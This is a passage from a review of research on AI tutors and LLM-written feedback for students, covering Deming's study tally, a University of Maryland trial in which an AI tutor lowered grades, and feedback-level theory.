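The economist David Deming reads the evidence more hopefully. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he reviewed 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. To check for publication bias, he looked at 14 studies whose researchers had registered their plans before collecting data, and found almost the same share of positive results (64%, against 65% overall).

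This check is sensible, but 14 studies are too few to be reassuring. With 9 positive results out of 14, the true share could be from about 35% to 87%. Researchers can also register a study and never release the results. Counting positive results doesn't show how large they are either, so Deming's tally is compatible with a true average effect of 0.2. Deming's practical conclusion, which doesn't depend on the tally, is that AI tends to harm learning when it supplies answers without any rules, but can be an excellent source of feedback for students who have done their own thinking first.

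### A course tutor that lowered grades

The largest recent trial at a university found harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Fifteen of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their course site (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to act more like a tutor.

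In courses where Liu and colleagues could compare one section with another, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participation on the course site, such as quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for other students.

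The trial randomly assigned instructors rather than students, so it has 30 independent units, not 2,379, and a few unusual instructors could affect the result. The fall in participation is harder to dismiss because it was large and similar in both comparisons. It also suggests that the harm may have come about because some students used the tutor instead of doing the exercises that were supposed to teach them.

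The trial reveals very little about comments on students' work because, as the same data show, students rarely asked for them. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or help with preparing for a test. Only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. On RiPPLE, too, students with optional help asked for it on only about 1% of their items.

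Barshay contrasts the trial with another study by Liu, of a maths practice tool called Goblins in Arizona middle schools. Teachers assigned problems, and an AI tutor helped pupils step by step. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Nobody assigned pupils to use it more, so keener pupils may have used it more and done better anyway. The two studies can't show that assigned practice is the safer design, though that is a reasonable guess.

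#### What tutoring can show about comments

Tutoring studies are relevant to written comments mainly because they show the risk of help that replaces a student's own work. Liu and colleagues cite research by Bastani and others in which general-purpose AI improved students' work while they had it but made their later work without it worse. Safeguards in the tutor could reduce this loss. Written comments carry less of this risk because they come only after the student has tried, but the risk returns if a comment gives away the answer before a second attempt.

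Good results from tutors don't carry over easily to comments either, because the gain may come from the conversation, the extra practice or the time spent.

Reviews of the best-designed studies also mix the two. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers in March 2026 and found only 20 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Students did better in maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it. By November, the AI Hub for Education (2026), the Stanford group behind both reviews, had counted 52 such papers. Five of the new studies of students were in American schools, where the March review had found none, but the group still warns against generalising from them. In *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, Meltzer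 (2026) cites a new research review as showing that AI tools can save teachers time and help them give better feedback, while evidence that students learn more is harder to find.

### Testing the levels

The trials above compared an LLM's comments with no feedback, standard messages or ready-made explanations. None of them varied the level of the comments and then gave students a new task to do alone.

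The University of Queensland experiment with directive and reflective comments came closer, but it varied the form of the advice more than its level. The benefit of self-assessment in Ates's experiment fits the idea that self-regulation matters for transfer, but it came from an exercise for the students, not from anything the LLM wrote.

The programming results also fit the model. An explanation of one compiler error is task-level feedback, and in Zhou and colleagues' trial such explanations helped mostly with the task they were about, as Hattie and Timperley would expect. But no group received process-level comments, such as a method for tracking down any error, and the benefit of those might have disappeared just as quickly. The model's claims about which level helps most remain largely untested for comments written by LLMs.
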